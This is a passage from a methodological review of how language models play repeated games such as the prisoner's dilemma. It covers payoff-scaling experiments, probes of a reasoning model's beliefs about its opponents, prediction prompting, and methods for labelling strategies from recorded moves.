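GPT-5 moved from Forgiver at low values of x to nearly constant defection at the highest ones. Claude Sonnet 4 played Forgiver at every value below 10. When x is above 5, an opponent can exploit Forgiver by always defecting, however long the game lasts. When x is 8, for example, that opponent earns 18 and 8 in alternate rounds, an average of 13, but would earn only 10 by cooperating. The prompt said only that the game would last "several rounds", but even expecting a very long game would not justify Claude's choice of Forgiver when x is above 5.

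This test predicts that cooperation should fall, but not by how much. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number gives an exact prediction, that cooperation should not change. If one choice pays more than another at the original scale, it still pays more when every payoff is ten times as large, so the best replies and the equilibria stay the same.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this prediction with penalties that the models had to minimise. At the original scale, each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received no penalty and the cooperator received 10. They multiplied the penalties by 0.01, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000, so the largest ranged from 0.1 to 10,000.

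Each of five models played against copies of itself in games with an announced length of ten rounds. For each model, the researchers ran every combination of the ten scales, five prompt languages, and four pairings of "cooperative" and "selfish" personas ten times. This produced 10,000 games and 200,000 moves, with 200 games for each model at each scale.

For each model, they calculated the average cooperation rate at each scale and subtracted the lowest from the highest. Chance alone would make this range larger than zero, so they used a permutation test to estimate the range to expect if scale made no difference. They shuffled the scale labels among whole games rather than single moves, because the moves within a game depend on one another, and recalculated the range after each of 2,000 shuffles. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a range at least as large as the observed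 one, and the smallest possible value is 0.0005.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Range | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.371 | 0.452 | 0.081 | 0.0025 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.399 | 0.494 | 0.095 | 0.0005 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.682 | 0.872 | 0.190 | 0.0005 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.438 | 0.680 | 0.243 | 0.0005 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.274 | 0.910 | 0.636 | 0.0005 |

All five models failed the test, but by very different amounts. Claude's cooperation rate changed by 8 percentage points, while Grok went from mostly defecting at tiny penalties to mostly cooperating at ordinary ones. An experimenter who ran only one scale could have described Grok as hostile or friendly, depending on the scale. Averaging over the models hides much of this variation. The five-model average has a range of only 0.154, because some models became more cooperative at scales where others became less so.

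Most of the large changes occurred at the low end of the scale. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes a similar pattern in an earlier test with fewer scales. Models defected more when the researchers multiplied the payoffs by 0.1, and played similarly at ordinary and high payoffs.

Parsing errors can't explain Grok's result. The program recorded a defection if it couldn't read a reply after three attempts, but Han and colleagues required that such cases make up no more than 2% of decisions in each collection run.

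Sensitivity to scale also doesn't prove that a model misunderstood the game. The prediction of no change assumes that only the stated penalties affect the model's choices. Suppose a model understands the game perfectly but treats betraying its partner as an extra 1-point penalty. At a scale of 0.1, defecting reduces its stated penalty by only 0.2 or 0.4 points in a single round, so it would cooperate. At a scale of 10, the reduction is 20 or 40 points, so it would defect. Qwen's slight decline in cooperation at higher stakes fits this pattern, but Grok changed in the opposite direction.

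Han and colleagues list four possible causes, which may act together. The story and persona stay the same while the numbers change, so the relative influence of the three may shift. Models may process decimals such as 0.02 differently from whole numbers, which would fit the concentration of changes at the low end. Each company's later training may have shaped how its model responds. The models may also have learned a distorted version of how people react to high and low stakes.

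The experiment can't separate these causes, because the penalties and the way they were written in the prompt always changed together. Han and colleagues propose a version that describes each outcome only by its rank, without numbers. Another option is to keep the penalty the same and change the unit, for example by writing a prison sentence as 0.5 years in some games and 6 months in others. If cooperation differed between the two, the size of the penalty couldn't be the reason.

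## What the agent believes about the other player

A model can interpret the payoffs and history correctly and still defect by mistake, because the best move also depends on the opponent's strategy. Cooperating usually increases its total payoff against tit-for-tat but not against a player who always defects. A model that confuses the two will choose the wrong move for a sensible reason, which the log won't show.

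Tirapongprasert and colleagues looked for this mistake in the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the small model mentioned earlier, which writes out its thinking before it answers. The model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five opponents: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and a random player that cooperated half the time. The prompt showed the last ten rounds but never named the opponent's strategy.

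### Reading a belief after every sentence

The researchers split the model's reasoning in each round into sentences. After each sentence, they cut off the text and added a multiple-choice question, asking either which of the five types the opponent was or which move to play. They read the probability the model gave to each option instead of having it write an answer. A round with 60 sentences therefore gives 61 readings for each question, including one before any reasoning. The model never sees these questions when it makes its real move.

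In round 14 of a game against the opponent that always cooperates, the model initially leaned towards cooperating and spent about ten sentences repeating the prompt. The probability of the correct opponent rose when the model noted that the other player had cooperated in almost all rounds. It then fluctuated as the model reread the history, and settled around sentence 34. About five sentences later, the probability of defecting jumped and stayed high. Defecting is the best reply to this opponent, so here the model defected because it had judged the opponent correctly.

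This order was typical. In the median round, the model's belief about the opponent reached its final value 29% of the way through the reasoning against always defect and 88% of the way through against tit-for-tat, while its choice of move settled at about 98%. Changes in the belief also predicted later changes in the move better than the reverse. This is consistent with the belief driving the move, but the model may simply discuss the opponent first.

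To find out which sentences mattered, the researchers deleted them one at a time. They ran the model over the remaining text and measured how much its next-word predictions changed in each later sentence, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Neighbouring sentences affect each other more, so the researchers compared each effect with the average effect between sentences the same distance apart. They counted two sentences as linked if the effect was at least eight times that average.

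In the round 14 example, deleting the sentence about the opponent's cooperation changed the predictions in the later sentences where the model settled on a belief. This is evidence that the model used the sentence and didn't just write it to justify a decision it had already made. The deletion doesn't directly test whether a different belief would have led to a different move.

### What the reasoning changed

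The next table compares the readings before any reasoning with those after the full reasoning. The "best move" columns give the average probability of the theoretically best move against the true opponent.

| Opponent | Correct opponent, before | Correct opponent, after | Best move, before | Best move, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Always defect | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
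| Random | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Grim trigger | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.35 |

Much of the apparent improvement from reasoning could come from a general shift towards defection. Reasoning seems to help against every opponent except tit-for-tat, which is the only one against which the model should cooperate throughout. Defecting is always the best move against the first three opponents in the table, and also against grim trigger once the model has defected. Before reasoning, the model's probability of defecting was about 30% against tit-for-tat and against each of the first three. Afterwards it was 65% against tit-for-tat and between 83% and 94% against the others.

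The model defected less against tit-for-tat than against the other strategies, and it tended to cooperate when it correctly identified tit-for-tat.

A model can make the right move without knowing whom it is playing. Against the random opponent, the model's probability of playing the best move was 0.87, but it identified the opponent only 26% of the time, when guessing among five options would give 20%. Defecting is a safe choice for a player who is unsure, and it is also the best move against a random opponent. A researcher who saw only the moves might conclude that the model had recognized its opponent as random.

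The low accuracy for grim trigger is partly unavoidable, because the rounds shown in the prompt are sometimes consistent with another strategy. Until the model defects, a grim player makes the same moves as one that always cooperates. After ten rounds of retaliation, the prompt shows only defections among the other player's moves, as it would for a player that always defects.

### How defection produces misleading evidence

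Against tit-for-tat, the model got worse at identifying its opponent as the game went on. The average probability it assigned to the correct opponent fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten, while its probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73. Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for always defect as mutual defections accumulated.

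The model's own moves caused those mutual defections. Suppose it cooperates for seven rounds and defects from round 8 onwards. Tit-for-tat cooperates in round 8 and then copies the model's defection in every later round. By round 19, a ten-round window covers rounds 9 to 18 and shows only mutual defection. An opponent that always defects would have produced the same ten rounds. The model concludes that it faces such an opponent and defects again, which adds another round of mutual defection to the history.

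A single defection does little harm in this game. With a 70% chance of another round, defecting once against tit-for-tat and then cooperating earns an expected 5 points over two rounds, compared with 5.1 for cooperating in both. The damage comes from continuing to defect once both players are defecting. That earns an expected total of about 3.3 points, while returning to cooperation earns 7, because the model gets nothing in the next round but can expect 3 points in each round after that.

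The model could also cooperate once to find out which strategy its opponent is playing. This loses 1 point against an opponent that always defects and gains about 3.7 against tit-for-tat, so it is worth doing whenever the model assigns tit-for-tat a probability above about 21%. The average reading of 0.43 is well above that, but it combines games in which the model was nearly sure of tit-for-tat with games in which it had nearly ruled it out. In the second group, continued defection was consistent with the model's estimate.

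In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model ended with the wrong opponent, it had considered the correct one earlier in its reasoning. In round 10 of one game, the probability of tit-for-tat was close to 1 from about sentence 50 to sentence 67. The model then reread one of its own defections, in round 3, and began to express doubt about its conclusion. By sentence 75, the probability of tit-for-tat was near zero and the probability of defecting was rising.

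The 94.6% figure is weak evidence that the model abandons correct beliefs as it reasons, because the correct answer, tit-for-tat, only has to lead once in a round to count. Tit-for-tat already led in about half of rounds before any reasoning, and the readings fluctuate a lot. With dozens of readings per round, it could easily lead once without the model ever having settled on it. It would help to know how often a wrong answer, such as grim trigger, also led at some point in the same rounds.

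The researchers also found that the model expressed less confusion in later rounds, whether or not it was right, and that it rarely recovered from a wrong conclusion. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* reports something similar in larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B. At first, the models' internal estimates of the opponent changed by about the right amount after each new move. By round 10, the correlation between actual and ideal changes had fallen by more than half, and the models were reacting too little to new evidence. A model like this could stay in the loop for some time after tit-for-tat had started cooperating again.

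Fear of exploitation may also have pushed the DeepSeek model towards defection. In round 17 of a game against tit-for-tat, it briefly considered the correct strategy, then turned to the idea that the opponent was trying to exploit it. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words a model's internal activity is pushing it towards. "Exploit" appeared in these estimates 605 tokens before the model wrote it. But the tool lists many candidate words at every position, so a word's presence is only weak evidence that it influenced the move.

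All of these probe results come from one fairly small model, with 14 billion parameters, playing against fixed opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, Affonso measured cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Those rates don't measure what the models believed, but such a wide range is a good reason not to assume that the smaller model's mistakes are typical.

The question about the opponent also forces a choice among five types. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026), human participants instead divided 100% among ten strategies, including always defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat. The most common answer, given by 56 people, was 10% for each strategy. A forced choice would have hidden this uncertainty. The percentages also let researchers calculate the best reply to a person's beliefs and compare it with the strategy that person chose. The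 same comparison for a language model would show whether its defection made sense given its beliefs.

### Predicting a move and acting on it

Correct beliefs don't help if the model ignores them. Akata and colleagues found an example in the Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game in which each player prefers a different option but neither scores anything unless both choose the same one. When they match on GPT-4's preferred option, GPT-4 gets 10 points and its partner gets 7, and the scores are reversed when they match on the other.

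GPT-4 played ten rounds with a partner that alternated between the two options. It chose its preferred option every time, so the players matched in only half the rounds. To find out whether GPT-4 had missed the pattern, the researchers asked it to predict the partner's next move. It predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 onwards. When they showed it the same history in the role of an outside observer, its predictions were correct from round 3. GPT-4 could evidently predict the partner's moves, but it didn't use those predictions when it played.

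The researchers then asked GPT-4 to predict the partner's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4 began alternating in round 5, exactly when its predictions became reliable. The share of rounds in which the players matched rose from 50% to 80%. With these payoffs, GPT-4's total score would rise from 50 to 71 points.

It is unclear how much of this gain came from the prediction itself. In its normal games, GPT-4 had to answer with a single token. The new prompt also told it to imagine the possible actions and their outcomes, so reasoning before it answered may have helped even without the prediction.

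In a further experiment with 195 people, the same prompt increased successful coordination in the Battle of the Sexes and raised the participants' scores. In the prisoner's dilemma, it slightly increased mutual cooperation but made no clear difference to scores. A smaller effect makes sense there, because a player who only wants points in the current round should defect whatever it expects the other player to do.

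In the prisoner's dilemma, Akata and colleagues also told GPT-4 in advance that the opponent described earlier, which defects only in the first round, would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in every round. Always defecting maximises its points against an opponent that never retaliates, so ignorance of the opponent's plans probably wasn't the only reason for its earlier defections. When they told it instead that other players sometimes make mistakes, it began to cooperate again. That statement may have changed how GPT-4 interpreted the first defection, or only suggested that it should forgive.

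These experiments are old. The paper appeared in 2025, but the journal received it in December 2023, and the other models were Claude 2, Llama 2 and two earlier OpenAI models. Newer models that reason by default may predict the other player's move anyway.

Newer evidence on having models predict the opponent's move before choosing their own is mixed. In *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026), models played 50-round matches of hide-and-seek. Each round, both players choose one of two options. The seeker wins a point if the choices match and loses a point if they differ, and the hider's payoffs are reversed. In one version the model gave only its move, while in the other it first described the opponent's strategy, predicted the opponent's next move and named the best reply.

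With its built-in reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 scored 9 more points per match as a hider when it predicted first, against an opponent that tries to model how the other player learns, but it showed no clear gain as a seeker. Against win-stay lose-shift, Qwen2.5-32B scored about 27 fewer points per match as a seeker and 32 fewer as a hider when it used the longer format with the prediction step. The Qwen comparison used older runs whose prompts differed in other ways, so the prediction step may not account for the whole drop.

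Asking a model for a prediction can help only if it reasons well about the other player. In another coordination game, *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) found that weaker models prompted to reason about the other player often did so incoherently, contradicting what the prompt said about the players' knowledge. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B were consistently coherent.

*Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) notes that asking people about their beliefs can distort their other decisions. Experimenters who only want to measure a model's beliefs should therefore ask about them in a separate call, as with comprehension questions.

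For GPT-5.4, forming the belief seems to be harder than using it. Xie and colleagues asked the model to estimate how likely its opponent thought the model was to choose each option. Its estimates were less accurate than answering 50% every time. When they replaced its estimates with the true values in a small test of 54 decisions, the share of best moves rose from 66.7% to 96.3%.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* reports contrary evidence. Simple classifiers trained to read information about the opponent from the models' internal activity were usually more accurate than what the models said when asked. In about 95% of games, the best reply to these readings would have earned more than the models' actual play. Not all of these gains were tiny, since Llama 3.1 70B achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over random play.

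The difference between the opponents may explain this conflict. In those payoff comparisons, the opponent chose each option with a fixed probability, so a model could estimate its strategy by counting past moves. Counting isn't enough against the hardest opponents in hide-and-seek, which adapted to the model's play. It also fails against tit-for-tat. After ten rounds of mutual defection, a count of the opponent's moves gives a 100% defection rate, even though the opponent would cooperate again one round after the model did.

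## Matching moves to named strategies, by rule and by trained classifier

Different strategies can produce the same moves, so researchers trying to name a model's strategy from its moves face the same problem the DeepSeek model had with tit-for-tat. They usually list candidate strategies and look for those that could have produced the recorded moves, either by exact comparison or with a program trained to recognise each strategy despite occasional errors. Likelihood methods, which estimate how common each strategy is across many games, also start from such a list.

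### Comparing the record with each candidate

In exact matching, the researcher works out what each candidate strategy would have played against the opponent's actual moves and keeps those that match the model's moves in every round. If several remain, they are observationally equivalent in that game, so no analysis of those moves can distinguish them.

The most strategies remain possible when the opponent always cooperates. Always cooperate, tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver all cooperate in every round against such an opponent. The constant cooperation that Pal and colleagues saw in their open-ended games therefore fits six of the seven strategies in the earlier table, all except always defect.

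An opponent that always defects separates more of the strategies. Against it, the always-cooperate strategy keeps cooperating, tit-for-tat and grim trigger cooperate once and then defect, and win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver alternate between cooperating and defecting. These moves still don't distinguish tit-for-tat from grim trigger, or win-stay lose-shift from Forgiver.

A mixture of moves works better. The table shows what each strategy plays against two six-round sequences that differ only in round 5.

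| Strategy | Against C D C D C C | Against C D C D D C |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C C C C C C | C C C C C C |
| Always defect | D D D D D D | D D D D D D |
| Tit-for-tat | C C D C D C | C C D C D D |
| Forgiver | C C D C D C | C C D C D C |
| Grim trigger | C C D D D D | C C D D D D |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C C D D C C | C C D D C D |

In the first sequence, the opponent defects in round 2, which separates always cooperate from the other strategies that open with C, because only always cooperate plays C in round 3. The opponent cooperates again in round 3, so tit-for-tat returns to C in round 4, while grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift keep defecting. When both players defect in round 4, win-stay lose-shift earns only 1 point, so it switches to C in round 5, while grim trigger stays with D.

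Tit-for-tat and Forgiver still play identically, because they differ only after mutual defection and neither reaches that outcome in the first sequence. If the opponent defects in round 5 instead, both players defect in that round. Tit-for-tat then defects again in round 6, while Forgiver cooperates. With that one change, each of the six strategies has a different record.

A researcher can therefore check before the experiment whether an opponent's moves will distinguish the strategies of interest. The opponent should defect after a period of cooperation, return to cooperation while the model is still retaliating, and defect at the same time as the model. A scripted opponent can do all this in six rounds, whereas two copies of a cooperative model playing each other may never do it.

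The candidates can include faulty versions of known strategies. A researcher who suspects that a model is misreading the history can add a player that attempts tit-for-tat but copies the opponent's move from two rounds earlier instead of the previous round. Against the first sequence, this player produces C C C D C D, which matches none of the strategies in the table. Among always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift, the closest is always cooperate, which mismatches two moves. Without the faulty candidate, the researcher would see a cooperative player with two unexplained defections, although the player was trying to reciprocate in every round.

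### Counting the moves that don't fit

Exact matching rejects a strategy if even one move breaks its rule. If a player accidentally departs from its strategy in 5% of rounds, the chance of a ten-round game without errors is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the method will reject the true strategy in about 40% of games. A researcher can instead count the moves that break each candidate strategy's rule and report the smallest count.

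Han and colleagues do this for the penalty-scaling games described earlier. For each strategy k they calculate

d_k = number of rounds in which a_t ≠ π_k(e_t),

where a_t is the player's actual move in round t, e_t is the outcome of the previous round, and π_k(e_t) is the move that strategy k prescribes after that outcome. Their list contains four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. The distance to the nearest rule is the smallest of the four counts.

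The outcome e_t comes from the moves that the player really made, including any mistakes. This affects the count a lot. Suppose a player opens with C C and then plays D D D D against an opponent that always cooperates:

| Candidate | Mismatches if the candidate replays the game from the start | Mismatches given the actual previous round |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 4 | 4 |
| Always defect | 2 | 2 |
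| Tit-for-tat | 4 | 4 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 4 | 1 |

A win-stay lose-shift player that defected by accident in round 3 would earn 5 points and then keep defecting, as its rule prescribes. Replaying the strategy from the start gives four mistakes, which makes always defect the nearest strategy. Counting against the actual history gives only one, so the nearest strategy is win-stay lose-shift. Neither count shows whether the model defected in round 3 by accident or because it had decided its partner was safe to exploit.

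### Training a network on simulated players

Researchers can instead train a classifier to recognize strategies despite errors. They write a short program for each strategy, run the programs through thousands of games with some of their moves flipped at random, and train a network to identify the strategy from the record. They then apply the network to a language model's games.

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses the same four strategies as Han and colleagues. The classifier's input describes each round by the previous round's outcome and the player's current move. R, S, T and P stand for the four outcomes, following the names of the payoffs, so S followed by D means that the player defected after being exploited. The classifier outputs a probability for each strategy, with the four adding up to one, and the strategy with the highest probability becomes the label.

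The researchers compared several kinds of classifier on games without errors and on games in which the simulated players departed from their strategies 5% of the time. Logistic regression and random forests did well on the games without errors but worse on those with errors. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary of earlier steps, did best, with an accuracy of about 94% on the games with errors. The researchers attribute this to the LSTM's use of the order of moves, since a single odd move matters less when the network also takes in the moves around it.

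They then applied the LSTM to ten-round games between language models and kept only games in which it assigned each player a label with a probability above 0.9. Mistral Large's labels were the most evenly spread, with 29.9% tit-for-tat, 26.1% always cooperate, 24.3% win-stay lose-shift and 19.7% always defect. Llama 3.1 405B's most common label was win-stay lose-shift, at 46.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels included 31.7% always cooperate and 29.6% win-stay lose-shift. GPT-4o's were 34.1% win-stay lose-shift, 26.4% always cooperate and 10.2% always defect, which leaves 29.3% for tit-for-tat.

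The paper interprets these shares as stable differences in how the models make decisions, but it describes those differences inconsistently. The results section emphasises Llama's win-stay lose-shift play, while the conclusion says Llama often defaults to always defect. The shares also vary with the prompt's language, and a badly translated objective could explain a higher share of always-defect labels in one language as easily as a different strategy could.

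Han and colleagues, a team with some of the same members, later trained a new LSTM on a much larger set of simulated games. For each of four error rates, they generated 161,280 ten-round records, divided equally among the four strategies, with opponents that moved at random. They trained the network only on the records with error rates of 0% and 5%, holding back a random fifth of these for testing.

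| Error rate of the simulated players | Included in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% and 5% (held-back records) | Yes | 98.5% |
| 10% | No | 93.6% |
| 20% | No | 81.1% |

The first figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Without errors, a strategy's ten moves depend only on the opponent's first nine, so each strategy can produce at most 2⁹, or 512, different records. The training and test sets drew on 40,320 error-free records per strategy, so almost every error-free record in the test set must have had exact copies in the training set. About 80% of the test records contain no errors, counting the error-free games at the 5% error rate. The results at the 10% and 20% error rates are better evidence, since far more of those records were new to the network.

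### Why accuracy on simulated players doesn't carry over

An accuracy of 98.5% means that the network usually identifies a player's strategy when it is one of the four the network can name. Nobody knows whether a language model is using one of those four. The network has no output for "none of these", so it must divide its probability among the four strategies whatever the player was doing. A probability above 0.9 therefore means that the moves fit one strategy much better than the other three, though they may fit all four poorly.

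Pal and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 plays grim trigger, which isn't among the four labels, so its moves can be mislabeled. Against an opponent that defects only in round 3, as in the made-up game near the start, a grim player's moves match win-stay lose-shift exactly. If the opponent keeps defecting after round 3, the grim player makes the same moves, but they match tit-for-tat. Even exact matching would name one strategy in each game and be wrong both times.

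Training the network on games against simulated random opponents causes another problem. Such an opponent nearly always defects at some point, and the strategies' moves begin to differ after its first defection. The chance that it cooperates in all of the first nine rounds is 1 in 512. Language models playing copies of themselves often cooperate throughout, so the network often has to label a kind of game that was almost absent from its training data.

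A probability filter doesn't help when several strategies fit the same moves. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation are equally likely under always cooperate, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift, so a well-calibrated network would give each a probability of one third, and the filter would discard the game. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* adds a rule-based step that gives a game every label that fits, and counts each label separately in its published shares. Discarding these games or counting them several times can distort the shares.

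Suppose a model cooperates throughout with a cooperative partner in 60 of 100 games and defects throughout in the other 40. If the filter discards the 60 unresolved games, the only remaining label is "always defect". If it keeps them and gives each three labels, there are 220 labels in total. "Always cooperate", "tit-for-tat" and "win-stay lose-shift" each make up 27% of these, and "always defect" makes up 18%. This is close to the distribution for Mistral Large. Mistral's games may have looked quite different, but an even spread of labels isn't good evidence that a model uses four strategies.

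Filtering also favours games that match a listed strategy. A model that played tit-for-tat in a tenth of its games and something unlisted in the rest could end up with mostly tit-for-tat labels, because the tit-for-tat games would pass the filter most easily. The researchers acknowledge that their filter excludes possible hybrid strategies, and they suggest analysing the low-confidence games separately for new kinds of behaviour.

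Accuracy also depends on how common each strategy is. Han and colleagues trained and tested the network on equal numbers of the four strategies. Suppose instead that only 1% of a model's games are tit-for-tat with 20% errors, and the network labels 81% of those correctly. If it also mislabels 6.3% of the other games as tit-for-tat, as it would if its mistakes were evenly spread, only about 12% of its tit-for-tat labels will be right.

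Real departures from a strategy also need not be random. The models in the games by Han and colleagues knew that each game would last ten rounds. A tit-for-tat player that planned to defect at the end would break the rule at the same point in every game, and a player that misread the history would break it whenever its move depended on the round it had misread. The simulated errors were spread evenly over all rounds, so we can't infer from the accuracy figures how the network would label either player.

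### How many real games fit a rule

The most informative results in the paper by Han and colleagues come from matching moves to rules without the network. The researchers first check whether each player's ten moves exactly match any of the four rules. If one rule fits, they assign that label. If several fit, they use the network to choose among those, and if none fits, they use it to choose among all four. They don't filter by probability, so every game gets a label, and they report how each label was assigned.

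The table shows how often exactly one rule fitted the moves, for the two smallest penalty scales and for the other eight. The last column gives the average number of rounds, out of ten, in which the move broke the nearest rule.

| Model | One rule fits, two smallest scales | One rule fits, other scales | Rounds breaking the nearest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% | 3.5% | 2.07 |
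| GPT-5.4 Nano | 9.8% | 7.6% | 2.12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 32.2% | 15.6% | 1.08 |
| Qwen3 235B | 72.1% | 53.6% | 0.74 |
| Grok 4.20 | 44.6% | 17.1% | 0.73 |

A low percentage in the middle columns can mean that games fitted no rule or that they fitted several. Claude's moves usually fitted none, as its distance of about two rounds suggests. Grok's low figure at the larger scales comes mostly from games that fitted several rules. At the largest scale, it cooperated in 86.5% of rounds and broke the nearest rule only 0.37 times per game, but constant cooperation with a cooperator fits more than one strategy. At the smallest scale, Grok often defected throughout, which fits only the always-defect strategy. Its play therefore became easier to describe as the penalties grew, even though the share of games with a unique match fell.

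Qwen made the same move in all ten rounds in 60% of its records, so its high figure doesn't make it a sophisticated player either. Constant defection always has a unique match, and so does constant cooperation if the partner defects at least once before the last round.

A distance of two rounds is large for a ten-round game. If a player and its opponent both tossed a coin in every round, the player would break its nearest rule 3.3 times on average, because one of the four rules usually fits fairly well by luck. Claude and GPT-5.4 Nano were closer to a rule than that, but not by much. Han and colleagues describe the two models as being at the edge of the range in which they tested the network, since an error rate of 20% means two errors in ten rounds. The models are probably beyond that range, because both averaged more than two mismatches with their nearest rule. Players with a 20% error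 rate would average two or fewer, since the nearest rule can't be further away than the one a player is following.

The next table shows where the labels came from. It covers 24,000 player records, two from each game, and includes a sixth model that the researchers report in their appendix.

| Label | Records | Only this rule fits | Several rules fit | No rule fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 11,312 | 23.6% | 36.9% | 39.6% |
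| Tit-for-tat | 2,277 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 94.6% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2,972 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 97.1% |
| Always defect | 7,439 | 35.6% | 0.0% | 64.4% |

Of the 24,000 records, about 23% fitted exactly one rule, 17% fitted several, and the remaining 60% fitted none. Only about 120 records matched tit-for-tat alone, and about 70 matched win-stay lose-shift alone. Nearly all the evidence for these two strategies therefore comes from the network's classification of games that fitted none of the rules.

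The network also labeled almost every unresolved game "always cooperate". The moves don't support this label over tit-for-tat or win-stay lose-shift, because all three strategies prescribe the same moves in most of those games. A table of these labels would make a model appear to cooperate unconditionally, even if it would have retaliated against the first defection.

The always-defect label is misleading in the other direction. At the original penalty scale, 41.2% of Claude's records had this label, but only 4.0% had a unique match to any strategy. A record of ten defections is always a unique match, because the other three strategies open with cooperation. Claude therefore cooperated at least once in at least nine out of ten of the records labelled always defect. It may have been retaliating, testing its partner or responding to a misread history, and the label doesn't distinguish between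 these.

The researchers also describe the models' play without naming a strategy. From the four conditional probabilities of cooperating, they calculate how strongly a player's move depends on each player's previous move:

reciprocity = [p(CC) + p(DC) − p(CD) − p(DD)] / 2

persistence = [p(CC) + p(CD) − p(DC) − p(DD)] / 2

Tit-for-tat scores 1 on reciprocity and 0 on persistence, and a player that always repeats its own last move scores the reverse. Persistence was higher than reciprocity in all five models, by between 0.05 (Claude) and 0.84 (Qwen). This suggests that the models weren't playing tit-for-tat with a few errors, regardless of how their strategies were labeled.

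But the persistence scores may exaggerate how much the models rely on their own last moves, because Han and colleagues calculate them from the cooperative and selfish personas' games combined. If half the players always cooperate and half always defect, the combined data show cooperation after every C and defection after every D. That gives a persistence of 1, even though no player's choice depends on its last move. Qwen's cooperation rate differed by more than 70 percentage points between the personas, so this could explain much of its score. Calculating persistence separately for each persona would reduce the problem.

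### From intentions to resemblance

The claims have become more cautious as the method has developed. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* aims to uncover the "latent behavioural intentions" behind the moves and explain why the models act as they do. It defines an intention as a rule that maps past moves to the next one, and states that language models have no genuine intentions, so its claim is narrower than the phrase suggests. But ten moves are too few to establish even such a rule.

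Han and colleagues used the same language and the same 0.9 filter in an early version of their paper. In the final version, they drop the filter, report how often no rule fits, and write that a label shows only which strategy the moves most resemble. They say that ten rounds can't establish that a model is executing tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift or grim trigger.

This later wording fits the evidence much better, but it limits how researchers can use the labels. "Claude's moves in this game looked more like always defect than like the other three strategies" is a reasonable summary of a record. Researchers can't use it to predict how Claude would respond to an opponent it hasn't met, as they could if they knew its strategy.

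### Grouping players without a list of strategies

Researchers can avoid a fixed list of strategies by grouping players by their behavior and then describing each group. *Inferring Strategies from Observations in Long Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Experiments* (Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues, 2022) did this with 188 people in Brussels. Each person read the instructions, took a short test on the rules, and played 100 rounds without knowing when the game would end. Ninety-two kept the same partner throughout, and the other 96 had a new partner every round. The payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0.

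The averages don't match any named strategy. People with a fixed partner cooperated 95% of the time after mutual cooperation, 57% after being exploited, 33% after exploiting the other player and 10% after mutual defection. (The published table gives 77% for the first figure, but its counts, 3,910 out of 4,122, give 95%.) A single person might behave this way, or the averages might combine several types of people.

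The researchers sorted the players in two stages with K-means, which divides data points into a chosen number of groups so that each point is close to the centre of its group. They first grouped people by how often they had experienced each of the four outcomes, then divided each group by how often people had cooperated after each outcome. The first stage matters because people whose partners never defected had no chance to show how they would respond to defection.

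Both versions of the experiment produced three groups at the first stage. With fixed partners, 30 people had mostly experienced mutual cooperation, 30 mostly mutual defection, and 32 a mixture. The second stage divided these groups into eight subgroups, and those with changing partners into 11. The groups overlap considerably. On the silhouette scale, where 1 means clearly separate groups and values near zero mean overlapping ones, the first-stage scores were 0.54 for fixed partners and 0.42 for changing partners, and the second-stage scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.69.

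The researchers then fitted a hidden Markov model to each subgroup. The model treats a sequence as generated by one or more unobserved phases, each with its own probabilities for the combinations of outcome and response. Unlike a single memory-one strategy, it can represent a player who starts by retaliating and later settles into cooperation.

Montero-Porras and colleagues found behavior that resembled tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift, but people didn't apply either strategy consistently. The resemblance can also be loose. For example, they associate one cooperative subgroup's first 25 rounds with win-stay lose-shift, which always defects after being exploited. In the fitted model for those rounds, people cooperated about 70% of the time after being exploited (being exploited and then cooperating makes up 29.2% of all observations, and being exploited and then defecting 12.5%). Researchers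 who sort people without a list of named strategies can still give the groups familiar names afterwards.

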